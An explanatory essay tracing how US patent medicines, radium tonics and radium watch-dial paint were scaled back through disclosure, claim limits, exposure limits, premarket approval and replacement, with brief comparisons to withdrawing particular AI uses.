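# How patent medicines, radium tonics and luminous paint were scaled back, and what that teaches about withdrawing AI uses

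## The three products and what scaling back meant

Patent medicines, radium tonics and radium-lit watch dials were consumer products that sold widely in the United States at various times between the nineteenth century and the 1960s. All three injured people, and all three later declined or disappeared, in different ways and at very different speeds. The wider technology survived in each case. Pharmacies kept selling drugs, and hospitals kept using radium to treat cancer after the tonics were gone. The three histories are therefore a natural comparison for anyone who wants to withdraw particular uses of artificial intelligence (AI) without abolishing it.

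### Patent medicines

A patent medicine was a branded remedy that its maker sold directly to the public, usually with secret ingredients. Despite the name, makers rarely patented these remedies, because a patent would have required publishing the formula. Such remedies dated from the seventeenth century, but the American Institute of the History of Pharmacy places their boom in the late 1800s. Americans needed no prescription then, and no law required manufacturers to disclose the ingredients, which often included alcohol or an opiate.

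Patent medicine makers were early masters of marketing. They built brand names, trademarks and oddly shaped packages, and advertised in newspapers in every region (James Harvey Young, *Patent Medicines*, 2011). The number of newspapers rose from 3,000 in 1860 to more than 20,000 in 1900 (Digital Public Library of America, *Newspaper Advertisements*). Many came to depend on the makers' money. The trade's lobby, the Proprietary Association, dates from 1881. When North Dakota passed a limited disclosure law, the association's members voted to pull their advertisements from every newspaper in the state, according to the University of Toledo Libraries.

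People bought patent medicines to treat themselves or their families. Advertisers aimed particularly at mothers, with pictures of screaming infants who turned calm after a dose. American Heritage traces part of the demand to the wounds and diseases that soldiers brought home from the Civil War. The War Department had bought one brand of bitters by the carload during the conflict. The journalist Samuel Hopkins Adams (1905) estimated in *The Great American Fraud* that Americans spent about $75 million a year on patent medicines, nearly a dollar a head.

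Many people kept buying remedies partly because they are credence goods, products whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using them. Buyers could credit a syrup with curing a cold that would have cleared up anyway, and a syrup containing an opiate does quiet a baby.

### Radium in the body

Radium is a radioactive metal, which means its atoms break apart on their own and give off radiation. Marie and Pierre Curie discovered it in 1898. Its longest-lived form, radium-226, takes about 1,600 years to lose half its radioactivity, according to the US Agency for Toxic Substances and Disease Registry's *Public Health Statement Radium* (1990). Radium-226 in the body therefore loses very little of its radioactivity over a lifetime, and the amount falls mainly as the body excretes it.

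The curie, the old unit of radioactivity, is 37 billion atomic breakdowns per second, the activity of one gram of radium, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's glossary entry *Curie (Ci)*. A microcurie is a millionth of that, so one microcurie of radium-226 weighs about a millionth of a gram and undergoes 37,000 breakdowns per second.

About 80% of swallowed radium soon passes out of the body, and the other 20% enters the blood. In the 1960s, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found the same 20% absorption for dial paint by having volunteers aged 63 to 83 swallow a mock version containing short-lived tracers.

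Radium in the blood goes mainly to bone because it resembles calcium. The two elements share a column of the periodic table and follow much the same path through the body, as *Radium Dial Workers* (Martinez, Jokisch and colleagues, 2021) explains. Radium settles first on the surfaces of bone. Much of it returns to the blood within hours or days, some moves deeper, and a small share is locked into the mineral crystals until the body breaks down and rebuilds that piece of bone. Radium is less likely than calcium to become fixed. In a mature adult, bone typically holds 20 to 40% of an injected dose after a day, 6 to 12% after a month and 2 to 4% after a year. Growing bone keeps more, which matters for the watch-dial factories because 37.5% of the 3,276 dial workers whom Martinez and colleagues are following were teenagers when first hired.

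What remains declines very slowly. The biophysicist Rowland (1994), first director of the centre at Argonne National Laboratory that studied radium in people, recounts how W. P. Norris and his associates worked out the curve. They measured patients at Elgin State Hospital in Illinois some twenty years after doctors there had injected them with known amounts. The fraction R still in the body t days after a dose fitted the formula

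R = 0.54 × t^(−0.52)

which gives 54% after a day, 9% after a month, 2.5% after a year and about 0.5% after twenty years. Scientists could also run it backwards. A person's body burden is the amount of a radioactive substance retained in the body, and someone with a burden of one microcurie twenty years after a single dose would, on this curve, have absorbed nearly 200. Later researchers built more detailed models of bone, so any estimate of an old dose depends partly on the model behind it.

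The damage comes mostly from alpha particles, clumps of two protons and two neutrons that decaying atoms throw off. Skin stops them, but inside the body they can release all their energy within a few cells. According to the EPA, the US environmental regulator, this causes more severe harm to cells and DNA than other types of radiation. Their short range also helps explain where the cancers appear. The International Agency for Research on Cancer's *Some Internally Deposited Radionuclides* (2001) reports that tumours in animal experiments developed where the radioactive material had settled. Among dial painters, it reports consistent increases in bone cancer related to alpha particles, and an excess of cancers in the sinuses and in the mastoid, the bone behind the ear. Radium-226 decays into radon, a gas, and Martinez and colleagues report that scientists attribute these head cancers to radon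 collecting in the cavities of the skull.

ATSDR's leaflet instead attributes radium's effects mostly to gamma rays, which can pass through a person. That is a sensible warning for someone standing near a waste site, but for swallowed radium the evidence on dial painters favours IARC's explanation, except possibly for some early deaths from anaemia. Rowland describes a worker at a New Jersey dial plant who died in 1922 and whose exhumed remains held almost no radium. He suspects that gamma rays from the plant's laboratory caused the death.

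By Rowland's figures, an adult woman who swallowed 5,000 microcuries over months or years, absorbing about 1,000, had a 30 to 50% chance of a radium-induced cancer. The chance of bone cancer appears very low below 100 microcuries absorbed, but above that it rises roughly with the square or cube of the dose. He stresses that most exposed people lived out their lives with no recognisable harm. That is probably true of the people scientists measured, but many early workers died before the main search for them began. The cancers appeared from five to more than fifty years after exposure, so a seller could do years of business before the first victim fell ill.

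### Radium tonics and luminous paint

Radium's medical reputation began with a real effect, since its radiation shrank tumours, but enthusiasm soon went beyond the evidence. In the NRC's *Radium Part I*, the agency's historian, Thomas Wellock, lists elixirs, pillows, razor blades and condoms among the goods that manufacturers claimed contained radium. Radium also had support from mainstream medicine. In 1913 the Standard Chemical Company of Pittsburgh, the leading American producer, launched a journal called *Radium* for physicians to report their results, and an advertisement for radium preparations in its May 1915 issue carried a statement of acceptance by the American Medical Association. State monopolies in Europe reserved radium for laboratories and doctors, while private firms controlled the American supply, according to *The Radium Industry in the United States* (University of Pittsburgh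 Press, 2022). The best-known tonic was Radithor, bottled water containing radium, which William J. A. Bailey of East Orange, New Jersey, sold in cases of thirty as a month's supply. Bailey claimed that each bottle contained two microcuries. A customer who drank a bottle a day for a year would have swallowed 730 microcuries and absorbed about 146, well above Rowland's 100. About 400,000 bottles were sold between 1925 and 1930, at a dollar each.

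Luminous paint used the same radiation to make light. Its makers mixed a little radium with an adhesive and zinc sulfide, which flashes when an alpha particle strikes it. Enough flashes make a steady glow. George Kunz reportedly painted the hands of his own watch with such a compound in 1903, and in 1913 Sabin von Sochocky, a physician, sold some 2,000 radium-dial watches to raise money for his medical research. The First World War multiplied demand, and by 1920 the industry had made more than a million watches and clocks. Householders could buy a do-it-yourself set called Undark for three dollars. The paint worked, and Rowland does not count watch wearers among the people it seriously harmed. The people injured were the workers, mostly young women, who swallowed radium when they pointed their brushes between their lips. Radium remained an ingredient of luminous paint until the 1960s, according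 to ATSDR's *Toxic Substances* page.

### Forms of retrenchment

Retrenchment means scaling back a product or use that is already on the market. Its forms differ in what a seller may still do afterwards.

Claim control restricts what a seller may say about a product but leaves the product on sale. A regulator can apply it to one firm at a time through a cease-and-desist order, which requires the firm to stop a specific practice, such as making a false claim. Disclosure is less restrictive in one respect, because the seller only has to list certain ingredients on the label and may then sell to anyone who still wants to buy.

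An exposure limit caps how much of a dangerous substance reaches a person, but it protects only the people it covers. A rule about brushes in a dial factory does nothing for a man drinking Radithor at home. A ban on sale is the strictest measure. It can be outright, or it can last until the seller meets a condition. Under premarket approval, for example, nobody may sell a product until a regulator has accepted evidence about it.

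A product can be replaced without any rule, when makers or buyers move to something that does the same job better or with less trouble. Sales or production can also dwindle because buyers or workers stay away. The U.S. Radium Corporation closed its dial-painting plant in Orange, New Jersey, by 1926 because bad publicity had made it hard to hire.

| Date | Product | What happened | Form of retrenchment | Source |
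|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1898 | Radium | The Curies discover the element | None | NRC |
| 1903 | Luminous paint | First American use, on a watch | None | Rowland |
| 1906 | Patent medicines | Congress requires labels to name certain drugs and forbids misrepresenting contents | Ingredients disclosed, claims restricted | American Institute of the History of Pharmacy |
| About 1925–26 | Luminous paint | Factories end the pointing of brushes with the lips | Exposure limited | Martinez and colleagues |
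| 1929 | Luminous paint | A federal labour report urges a ban on importing and making radium dials; production continues | Bar on sale proposed only | Rowland |
| Early 1930s | Radium tonics | Radithor disappears after the death of one heavy user, Eben Byers; the Federal Trade Commission has a hand in ending its false advertising | Claims restricted, then product gone | Rowland, NRC |
| 1938 | Medicines | Congress requires clearance before a new drug goes on sale | Sale barred until cleared | American Institute of the History of Pharmacy |
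| 1941 | Luminous paint | A federal advisory committee sets a limit of 0.1 microcurie of radium in a worker's body | Exposure limited | Rowland |
| After 1945 | Radium in medicine and industry | Isotopes from nuclear reactors take over most uses | Product replaced | NRC |
| 1950s | Medicines | Congress formally separates prescription from over-the-counter drugs | Sale of some drugs barred without a prescription | American Institute of the History of Pharmacy |
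| 1960s | Luminous paint | Radium drops out of the paint | Product replaced | ATSDR |

Patent medicines have no final row because they never clearly ended. The American Institute of the History of Pharmacy describes a gradual decline and says they arguably still exist in some form. Radium dials lasted about four decades after doctors first linked the paint to disease, under increasingly strict exposure limits. Radithor disappeared well under ten years after its launch.

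### Terms for the comparison with AI

A general-purpose model is an AI model that people can put to many uses its developer did not individually choose, such as drafting letters or advising on rashes. The developer builds an AI system, and the deployer is the organisation that puts it to a particular use. If a hospital buys a model and uses it to sort incoming patients, the hospital is the deployer. An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download, copy and run without the developer, so the developer cannot later switch it off. Radium refiners were in a loosely similar position to AI developers. They promoted some uses themselves, but physicians, clock companies and tonic sellers made many of the decisions about where the radium went.

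A use counts as inappropriate if it injures people, if it does not do what its seller claims, or if someone imposes it on people who cannot refuse it. Any one of these is enough. Luminous paint worked as its makers promised, but it maimed the women who applied it. Radithor injured its buyers and did not deliver what Bailey promised. The injections at Elgin State Hospital raise the question of refusal regardless of their effect on health, because most of the 32 patients had a diagnosis of what doctors now call schizophrenia, and a patient in a state mental hospital around 1930 was in a poor position to refuse an injection.

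## Patent medicines and the limits of labelling

The first federal law to deal with patent medicines, the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906, was mainly a labelling law. It made manufacturers print certain facts on the bottle but let them keep selling the remedies. Americans' spending on the remedies kept rising for years afterwards. Only later laws, passed in 1938 and 1962, made sellers produce evidence before selling.

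### How the 1906 Act passed

Congress had been failing to pass a food and drug law since at least 1890. *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform* (Law and Libecap, 2006) traces most of the failures to fights between rival producers. Senator Paddock of Nebraska introduced a bill against adulterated food in 1890. Corn and hog farmers liked it because lard bulked out with cottonseed oil was taking their market. The Senate passed a weakened version in 1892, but the cottonseed producers' allies stopped it in the House. Makers of two rival kinds of baking powder helped stall later bills because each feared wording that would favour the other. Distillers of straight whiskey wanted blended whiskey labelled as a mixture, and the blenders organised against any bill that would make them reveal their recipes.

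Including medicines in a bill brought in more opponents. Most patent medicines were not on the two official lists of recognised drugs, the US Pharmacopoeia and the National Formulary, so a bill could cover them only by defining "drug" more broadly. A committee of the Proprietary Association predicted that a broad definition "would practically destroy the sale of proprietary remedies in the United States". Newspapers that depended on medicine advertising lobbied on the same side.

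State law did not fill the gap. Nearly every state passed a pure food law between 1880 and 1900, but only half of those laws assigned enforcement to a particular agency. An out-of-state firm could also escape a state's rules by shipping its goods in an unopened original package. Law and Libecap found little evidence that manufacturers had corrupted the state regulators, and they blame small budgets instead.

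The supporters had mixed motives too. The Women's Christian Temperance Union objected to the alcohol in the remedies. The American Medical Association (AMA) objected that the remedies were dangerous, but its members were also losing patients to them. Harvey Wiley, the chemist who ran the Bureau of Chemistry in the Department of Agriculture, campaigned for years. He fed preservatives to volunteers from the department's staff, known as the "poison squad", and lectured to women's clubs about adulteration. His bureau stood to gain the job of enforcing any new law, and some state regulators distrusted his ties to particular manufacturers.

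The deadlock began to break in the autumn of 1905, when Samuel Hopkins Adams published his series on patent medicines in *Collier's*. Adams told readers that their money was buying alcohol, opiates, heart depressants and, above all, "undiluted fraud". In November his colleague Mark Sullivan explained in the same magazine why newspapers were quiet about the trade, printing advertising contracts that became void if the newspaper's state passed a law against proprietary medicines. The North Dakota boycott was therefore not an isolated case, since the contracts already contained the threat.

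Wiley worked closely with Adams on the articles. His chemists also supplied reform groups with analyses of particular remedies, and women's organisations sent Congress many petitions. The AMA reprinted the series in its journal and circulated it to physicians, who also lobbied. The Senate passed the bill on 21 February 1906 by 63 votes to 4. The House followed in June, after Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* had disgusted the public with Chicago's meat-packing plants, and President Theodore Roosevelt signed the Act on 30 June.

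### Two votes in the Senate

Law and Libecap tested whether the magazine campaign changed the politics. They compared the 1906 Senate vote with the only earlier recorded vote they could find, a vote on 3 March 1903 on a very similar bill. For each vote they fitted a probit model, a statistical method that relates a yes-or-no outcome to several influences at once. Most of the influences were features of the senator's home state, such as the value of patent medicines made there per head. They used temperance union dues per 1,000 people as a proxy for organised reformers. The model also accounted for the senator's party and ideology.

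A positive coefficient means that senators from states with a higher value of that variable were more likely to vote yes. The standard error, in brackets, measures the uncertainty in the coefficient.

| Influence in the senator's state | 1903 | 1906 |
|---|---|---|
| Patent medicine production per head | −0.73 (0.31) | −0.20 (0.22) |
| Temperance union dues | 1.30 (0.95) | 3.87 (1.34) |
| Physicians per 1,000 people | 0.14 (0.39) | 0.63 (0.37) |
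| Makers of straight whiskey | 2.23 (0.62) | 1.94 (0.71) |
| Makers of blended whiskey | −6.76 (0.43) | −0.26 (0.71) |

In 1903 the medicine trade's influence was negative and statistically significant, while the effect of temperance dues was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. By 1906 the reverse was true. (The very large 1903 figure for blended whiskey probably means only that none of the six senators from Illinois, Indiana and Ohio voted yes.) Law and Libecap conclude that the exposés roused reformers and made it riskier for a senator to side with the trade.

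That reading is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weaker than it seems. A coefficient can go from significant to insignificant without changing by a significant amount. The two medicine coefficients differ by 0.53, with an uncertainty of about 0.38 if the two votes are treated as independent. The temperance dues coefficients differ by 2.57, with an uncertainty of about 1.64. Neither difference is roughly twice its uncertainty, the usual standard for significance.

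Senators were also voting on different questions on the two dates. In 1903 they voted on whether to take up the bill, one day before that Congress expired, so a senator could vote no simply because time was short. In 1906 they voted on passage, and the bill passed 63 to 4. Yet the 1906 data show just 71% of senators voting yes, which fits that tally only if absent senators are counted with the noes. The 1906 coefficients must therefore mostly reflect differences between senators who voted yes and senators who were absent. Some of the absent senators may have been avoiding the issue, but others may have been ill or travelling.

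The dates also raise a problem for part of the explanation. Law and Libecap find that Republicans had become more likely to vote yes, and they credit Roosevelt's pressure on his party after *The Jungle* appeared. But the book came out a few days after the Senate vote, although a socialist weekly had already serialised it, and Roosevelt had asked Congress for a food and drug law in December 1905. Sinclair's book probably helped in the House, but Adams's series is more likely to have influenced the Senate. Two roll calls can show that the alignment of interests shifted in the expected direction between 1903 and 1906, but they cannot separate the effect of Adams's articles from that of Roosevelt's message or the arrival of new senators.

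### What the Act required and how it weakened

The Act prohibited the shipment of adulterated or misbranded food and drugs across state lines. It defined drugs to include anything intended to cure, mitigate or prevent disease, so the Proprietary Association lost its main fight. A medicine was misbranded if its label made a statement about the product or its ingredients that was "false or misleading in any particular", or if it left out the amount of certain drugs, including alcohol, morphine, opium, cocaine, heroin, chloroform and cannabis. Makers could keep the rest of the formula secret. They did not need permission to sell, and the Act did not cover their newspaper advertisements. The fine for a first illegal shipment was at most $200.

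Disclosure helped buyers avoid dangerous remedies. The AMA linked Kopp's Baby's Friend, a teething medicine containing opium, to ten children's deaths in three years, and a parent who saw morphine or opium on a label could choose something else. An often-repeated estimate is that sales of opiate remedies fell by about a third after 1906, though its basis is hard to trace. But most remedies were not dangerous, and a list of dangerous drugs could not warn buyers that a harmless remedy was useless. *The Elasticity of Demand With Respect to Product Failures* (Troesken 2010) cites an analysis of 938 secret remedies from the late 1870s, which found that about 22% had violent or poisonous ingredients and 52% had only harmless or inert ones.

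Some manufacturers used the law as a selling point. They could file a guarantee with the government that their goods complied, and many then printed "Guaranteed under the Food and Drugs Act" on the package. Buyers could mistake this for a federal endorsement of the medicine, and officials eventually ordered manufacturers to remove the phrase from labels.

The courts then narrowed the ban on false statements. The government prosecuted O. A. Johnson of Kansas City because the labels on his "Mild Combination Treatment for Cancer" falsely promised a cure. In *United States v. Johnson* (1911) the Supreme Court ruled for Johnson by six votes to three. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes held that Congress had meant to punish false statements about what a product was, perhaps including its strength and purity, but not about what it could cure. Punishing claims about cures, he reasoned, would put government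 officials in charge of medical questions on which opinions differed. Justice Charles Evans Hughes dissented. He accepted that honest opinions about treatment could differ, but thought that some claims were simply false, such as the claim that a worthless mixture could cure cancer.

Congress responded in 1912 with the Sherley Amendment, which brought claims of cure back under the Act, but only if they were "false and fraudulent". The government had to prove both that the medicine did not work and that the seller knew this, or at least intended to deceive. The amendment therefore did not reach sellers who believed in their medicines or could convincingly claim to.

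Testimonials had always sold patent medicines, and after 1912 they also helped to protect the sellers in court. One example is Banbar, an extract of horsetail weed that its promoter offered to diabetics. By the early 1930s diabetics could get insulin, and abandoning it for Banbar could kill them. The government produced death certificates for people whose grateful letters the promoter had used, but it lost the case because the letters were evidence that he might have believed in his product.

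According to Law and Libecap, Wiley at first enforced the Act in ways that favoured makers of straight whiskey and of food without preservatives, but his successors were career officials with no such attachment. The bureau was small and found it hard to win in court, so it relied on inducements, certifying the quality of products and giving firms technical advice. Many foods improved, but this approach worked only where firms had something to gain. Medicine sellers had little to gain from better information and many were fly-by-night operators, so the bureau never brought the trade under control. The Act achieved less in this part of the market than in any other, although patent medicines had done the most to rouse the reformers.

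Britain also tried exposure, but with even less law behind it than the United States, where a bill was already pending when the exposés appeared. In 1909 the British Medical Association published *Secret Remedies*, a book of chemical analyses that listed the cost of each remedy's ingredients beside its retail price. It found that Beecham's Pills consisted of aloes, ginger and soap, and that a box selling for just over a shilling contained about half a farthing's worth of ingredients, or roughly 1% of the price. Many newspapers refused to advertise the book. A parliamentary committee took evidence for two years and recommended a register of remedies and controls on advertising, but its report appeared in August 1914, as Britain entered the First World War, and the government did not act on it. Makers did not have to disclose their ingredients on the label until 1941. The exposure embarrassed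 the British trade for a few years, but Beecham's Pills stayed on sale until the 1990s.

### Why buyers kept buying

Troesken compiled figures for American spending on patent medicines from 1810 to 1939. In 2009 dollars, spending per person rose from $2.94 in 1860 to $12.69 in 1889, $26.07 in 1919 and $44.89 in 1939. On these figures, the Act did not shrink the trade, but it may have slowed its growth. Average growth fell from about 5% a year between 1860 and 1889 to about 2.4% between 1889 and 1919, and Troesken suggests that the arrival of federal regulation played a part. But he dates the slowdown to about 1900, some years before the Act, and figures thirty years apart cannot show whether the Act contributed.

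Troesken also tabulates eighteen well-known remedies with the first and last years in which he found each on the market. Sixteen of them outlasted 1906, and six were still there in 1958 or 1959, including Lydia Pinkham's Vegetable Compound and Perry Davis's Painkiller. He chose long-lived brands, so the list leaves out the thousands that failed, and some dates are doubtful, such as 1638 for Peruna, a tonic from Ohio. Still, if the labelling law had made these businesses unworkable, more of the listed brands would have disappeared.

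Troesken's explanation is that people seeking a cure do not respond to failure as other customers do. Suppose a sick woman would pay 500 for a medicine certain to cure her. She does not know whether any medicine works, so she will pay 500 multiplied by the chance she gives it. Troesken sets that chance at

chance = 1 / (k + f)

where f is the number of failures she has seen, in herself or others, and k is her medical knowledge, with 1 standing for complete ignorance. Before any failures she gives the medicine a chance of 1 and will pay the full 500. One failure halves that to 250. He contrasts this with an ordinary customer, who lowers her estimate by a fixed step each time and gives up after five failures.

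| Failures seen | Patient who never quite gives up | Customer who gives up after five |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 |
| 1 | 250 | 400 |
| 2 | 167 | 300 |
| 3 | 125 | 200 |
| 5 | 83 | 0 |
| 3,000 | 0.167 | 0 |

The patient's estimate falls quickly at first and then hardly at all. After 3,000 failures she will still pay 0.167, so a seller who can make and market a bottle for less than that still has a customer. At a price of 1, she keeps buying until she has seen 500 failures. Education has surprisingly little effect in this model. Raising her knowledge from 1 to 10 cuts her opening offer from 500 to 50, but at a price of 1 she stops only nine failures sooner.

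Troesken treats advertising as false good news and subtracts it from the bottom of the fraction. A woman who has seen three failures and two convincing testimonials will pay 500 / (1 + 3 − 2), or 250, the same as after a single failure. He also varies the speed of learning by raising f, the number of failures, to a power. If the power is 2, three failures without testimonials cut her offer to 50 instead of 125. Sellers gain most from lying where buyers learn slowly, because each failure only slightly reduces what buyers will pay.

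The model also explains how a useless product can outsell a good one. Suppose four people fall ill, one in each period, and each buys one bottle per period until cured. If one bottle cures them, the seller sells one bottle in every period. If the medicine never works, sales rise from one bottle in the first period to four in the fourth, because nobody stops buying.

This result depends on Troesken's choice of a formula in which hope never reaches zero, which keeps the market from dying out. He defends the choice by arguing that patients before 1950 had no theory that would let them rule a medicine out, so they could only learn by trying. He quotes the chemist Albert Prescott, who in the 1880s compared the search for a remedy to gambling. The trade's own conduct is better evidence. After allowing for an industry's size and its other costs, Troesken finds that medicine makers spent 62 to 73%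 more than expected under the census heading that mostly covered advertising. In 1906 a medical journal described a broker with seven million letters from patients for sale or rent, 55,000 of them about tuberculosis. The broker's pitch was that people who had tried one remedy would keep trying others until they died. This matches Troesken's formula and suggests that those who made money from repeated failure understood the pattern well.

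He is less persuasive when he treats almost all the remedies as worthless. As he notes, most brands of sarsaparilla contained potassium iodide, which helped some people with an underactive thyroid. Honest praise from those people could persuade others with different illnesses to buy a bottle. Laxatives and sedatives had quick, noticeable effects that patients could mistake for the start of a cure.

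### What the census counted

A weakness in the spending figures limits what they can show about 1906. Troesken uses the census category "patent medicines" without spelling out what it included. The Census Bureau's *Classifications by Industries for the Census of Manufactures, 1909* (1910) lists bitters, tonics, pills, salves and liver pads under "Patent medicines and compounds", but also tooth paste, hair dye, insect powder and household ammonia. Druggists' preparations had a separate class. Clerks generally assigned each factory to a single class by its most valuable product. Some of the growth in "patent medicines" was therefore growth in tooth paste and other goods that did roughly what their makers promised.

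That separation ended before 1939. The Census Bureau's *15th census of United States* (1931) listed druggists' preparations and patent medicines separately for 1929. According to Fabricant's *Value Added by Manufacturing Industries* (1940), the census merged them into a single industry called "drugs and medicines" between 1931 and 1933. The relevant volume of the Census Bureau's *Manufactures, 1939* (1941) has "drugs" and "medicines" in its title and no mention of patent medicines. Unless Troesken found another way to split them, his 1939 figure includes drugs that doctors prescribed.

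*Chemical Products* (Fabricant, 1940) allows a rough correction. It gives each industry's share of the value added by chemical manufacturers, which is the value of their output less materials and similar costs. In 1929 patent medicines contributed 13.0% and druggists' preparations 4.7%, so druggists' preparations made up a little over a quarter of the two together. If the split was the same in 1939, druggists' preparations account for about $12 of the $44.89, leaving about $33 a head for patent medicines, which would be a rise of roughly a quarter since 1919 instead of nearly three-quarters. The true figure could be lower still, because new prescription drugs were selling well by 1939.

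Some official totals from the period covered even more products. Time's *Medicine* reported a government figure of about $314 million for a year's wholesale trade in "proprietary medicine", which included prescription goods, disinfectants, insecticides and fungicides. Production costs made up less than 30% of that sum, and most of the rest went on advertising.

The correction does not change the main point. Spending doubled between 1889 and 1919, before the merger, and even the reduced 1939 figure is higher than the 1919 one. Toothpaste would have to account for much of the 1939 figure for spending to have fallen. But it is doubtful that demand rose strongly right up to the Second World War, and anyone using the series to predict whether buyers will abandon bad AI products should put more weight on the long-lived brands than on the final figure.

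### From labels to proof

By 1933 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the successor to Wiley's bureau, wanted a stronger law. Its staff put together an exhibition of harmful and useless products, including Banbar, that the agency could not act against under the 1906 Act. A reporter named the exhibition the "Chamber of Horrors". A new bill reached Congress that year and stalled, as bills had in the 1890s.

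In the autumn of 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, began selling Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid form of a new drug that was effective against streptococcal infections. The company's chief chemist had found that the drug dissolved well in diethylene glycol, a chemical relative of antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity, which no law required it to test. The elixir killed 105 people, 34 of them children, mostly through kidney failure.

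FDA inspectors used shipping records and went door to door to recover more than 234 of the 240 gallons. An "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol and this one had none, so they could seize it as misbranded. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no power to take a lethal medicine off the market. The company paid a fine of $26,100, the largest under the 1906 Act.

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 dropped the requirement to prove fraud, so a false claim of cure on a label was illegal whatever the seller believed. Power over most advertising went to the Federal Trade Commission. The Act also introduced a limited form of premarket approval. The maker of a new drug had to send the FDA evidence that it was safe, and could start selling after sixty days if the agency raised no objection. A remedy already on sale under the old Act could stay on sale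 without this evidence, provided its label made the same claims as before.

A maker still did not have to show that a drug worked. If the FDA thought a safe medicine was useless, it had to go to court and prove the label false, one product at a time. Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee held hearings on the drug industry from 1959, but his bill was in trouble by 1962. That summer Americans learned that thalidomide, a sedative widely used in Europe, had caused thousands of severe birth defects. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had kept it off the American market by repeatedly asking its maker for better evidence of safety. In October Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which required "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from well-controlled studies and required the FDA to approve a drug before its maker could sell it. Thalidomide did work as a sedative, but the scandal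 over its safety gave Kefauver the votes for the efficacy rule he had already proposed.

The 1962 law also applied to drugs that the FDA had cleared on safety alone since 1938. In 1966 the agency asked the National Academy of Sciences to judge them, and the Academy's specialist panels reviewed the claims for each product. If a panel found the evidence inadequate, the maker had to supply proper trials or lose its approval. Some firms resisted, including Upjohn, which went to court to keep selling Panalba and lost. Panalba was a profitable combination of two antibiotics that the panels had judged ineffective as a fixed mixture. In 1973 the Supreme Court confirmed that the FDA could withdraw a drug without a hearing if its maker had no adequate studies.

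By 1984 the agency had found 2,225 of 3,443 products effective and 1,051 not effective, with 167 cases still pending. Nearly a third of the drugs it had judged had failed, and these had already passed a safety review. From 1972 the FDA also examined non-prescription medicines, the closest modern equivalent of the old patent remedies. It judged them by ingredient because there were far too many products to review one by one, and in 1990 it barred 223 ingredients in one rule.

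Under the Sherley Amendment, the government had to prove that a remedy was worthless and that its seller knew it. After 1962, a seller without a good trial could no longer sell the product, whatever the seller believed about it. This change came 56 years after the first Act, and the review of older drugs took about two more decades. Remedies on sale before 1938 could still escape both tests if their ingredients and claims had stayed the same.

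## Radium tonics and the order against Radithor

Under the 1906 Act and its 1912 amendment, a remedy could stay on sale if its label described the contents truthfully and its seller seemed to believe in it. This worked badly for radium tonics, because the honestly labelled ones were dangerous, while those without radium were just expensive water. Federal officials still put much of their effort into pursuing fakes and weak preparations. When the Federal Trade Commission acted against Radithor, which did contain radium, it restricted what William Bailey could say about the water but left him free to sell it.

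### How radium became a medicine

Joseph Flannery, a Pittsburgh vanadium producer, entered the radium business after doctors diagnosed his sister with cancer in 1909. He took her to Europe for treatment and found radium scarce and closely controlled. The company he founded, Standard Chemical, needed about 500 tons of ore for each gram of radium and had to create most of its own market, according to the University of Pittsburgh Press history. A gram sold for $120,000 or more.

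The government nearly took control of the radium supply. In December 1913 Franklin Lane, the secretary of the interior, urged Congress to place radium ore found on public land under federal control. Doctors who feared a shortage for cancer patients supported the idea, but the mining companies defeated it. If Lane had succeeded, Bailey would have found it harder to buy radium in bulk. But Lane's supporters worried about price and foreign buyers, not safety, so a federal monopoly might still have supplied tonic makers.

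Doctors mainly used radium to treat cancer, burning away tumours with sealed tubes or needles placed against them. Standard Chemical wanted more customers, and its laboratory director, Frederick Proescher, tried injecting radium for other diseases. Rowland recounts that Proescher injected 34 people and described in detail 16 arthritis patients, who had received 70 to 350 microcuries each. Proescher reported that patients tolerated up to 1,000 microcuries well, and he put the lethal dose at 60,000. By Rowland's much later figures, 1,000 microcuries carried a high risk of cancer, but Proescher published in 1913 and 1914, too soon for any such cancers to have appeared.

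William Cameron, a physician at the company's sales subsidiary, edited the journal *Radium* and directed a free radium clinic in Pittsburgh, according to *Standard Radium Solution for Drinking (ca. 1915-1925)* from Oak Ridge Associated Universities (ORAU), which keeps a collection of old radioactive products. C. Everett Field managed the subsidiary's New York office for about a year, then built a lucrative practice and reported in 1926 that he had given 6,000 radium injections. Findley John, a doctor in the Midwest, treated hundreds of patients. Argonne's researchers later traced 29 of them and found that five had developed bone cancer and a sixth had developed cancer of the mastoid.

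Field and John both took radium, and John gave it to his wife. They seem to have been sincere, which made them more persuasive to patients than obvious swindlers. The historian Maria Rentetzi, quoted in Popular Science's *The radioactive ‘miracle water’ that killed its believers*, argues that radium became mainstream because the radium industry wanted it to. The evidence on Standard Chemical supports her argument, although the company found many willing doctors.

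### Policing fake radium

Most early radium remedies contained no radium because it cost too much. Samuel Hopkins Adams wrote that one of them, Radol, had "exactly as much radium as dishwater does", as Daugherty recounts. Officials therefore had good reason to check whether a seller's radium was real.

*Federal Trade Commission v. Kay* (1929), decided by the federal appeals court in Chicago, concerned a product called "Kay-Radium". Abbott Kay made it in a laboratory at home and advertised it in magazines at $10 a milligram, when genuine radium cost about $110. The government's Bureau of Standards tested samples with photographic film and an electroscope, an instrument that responds to radiation, and found no appreciable radioactivity. Several patients testified that the product had helped them. The Commission's witnesses attributed this to mental suggestion, and the judges remarked that patients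 often misjudge what has made them better.

The court upheld the Commission's order but rewrote a clause it found too broad. The new wording barred Kay from describing any product as radium unless it passed the film and electroscope tests. This made sense for cancer patients, since a plaque without radium could not shrink a tumour, but for people who drank radium it favoured the more dangerous product.

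The case also showed how weak the Commission's orders were. The Commission issued its complaint in December 1922. Kay replied to the revised order of 1928 that he had no intention of giving up his business, and the Commission had to ask the court to enforce the order. The court ruled almost seven years after the complaint.

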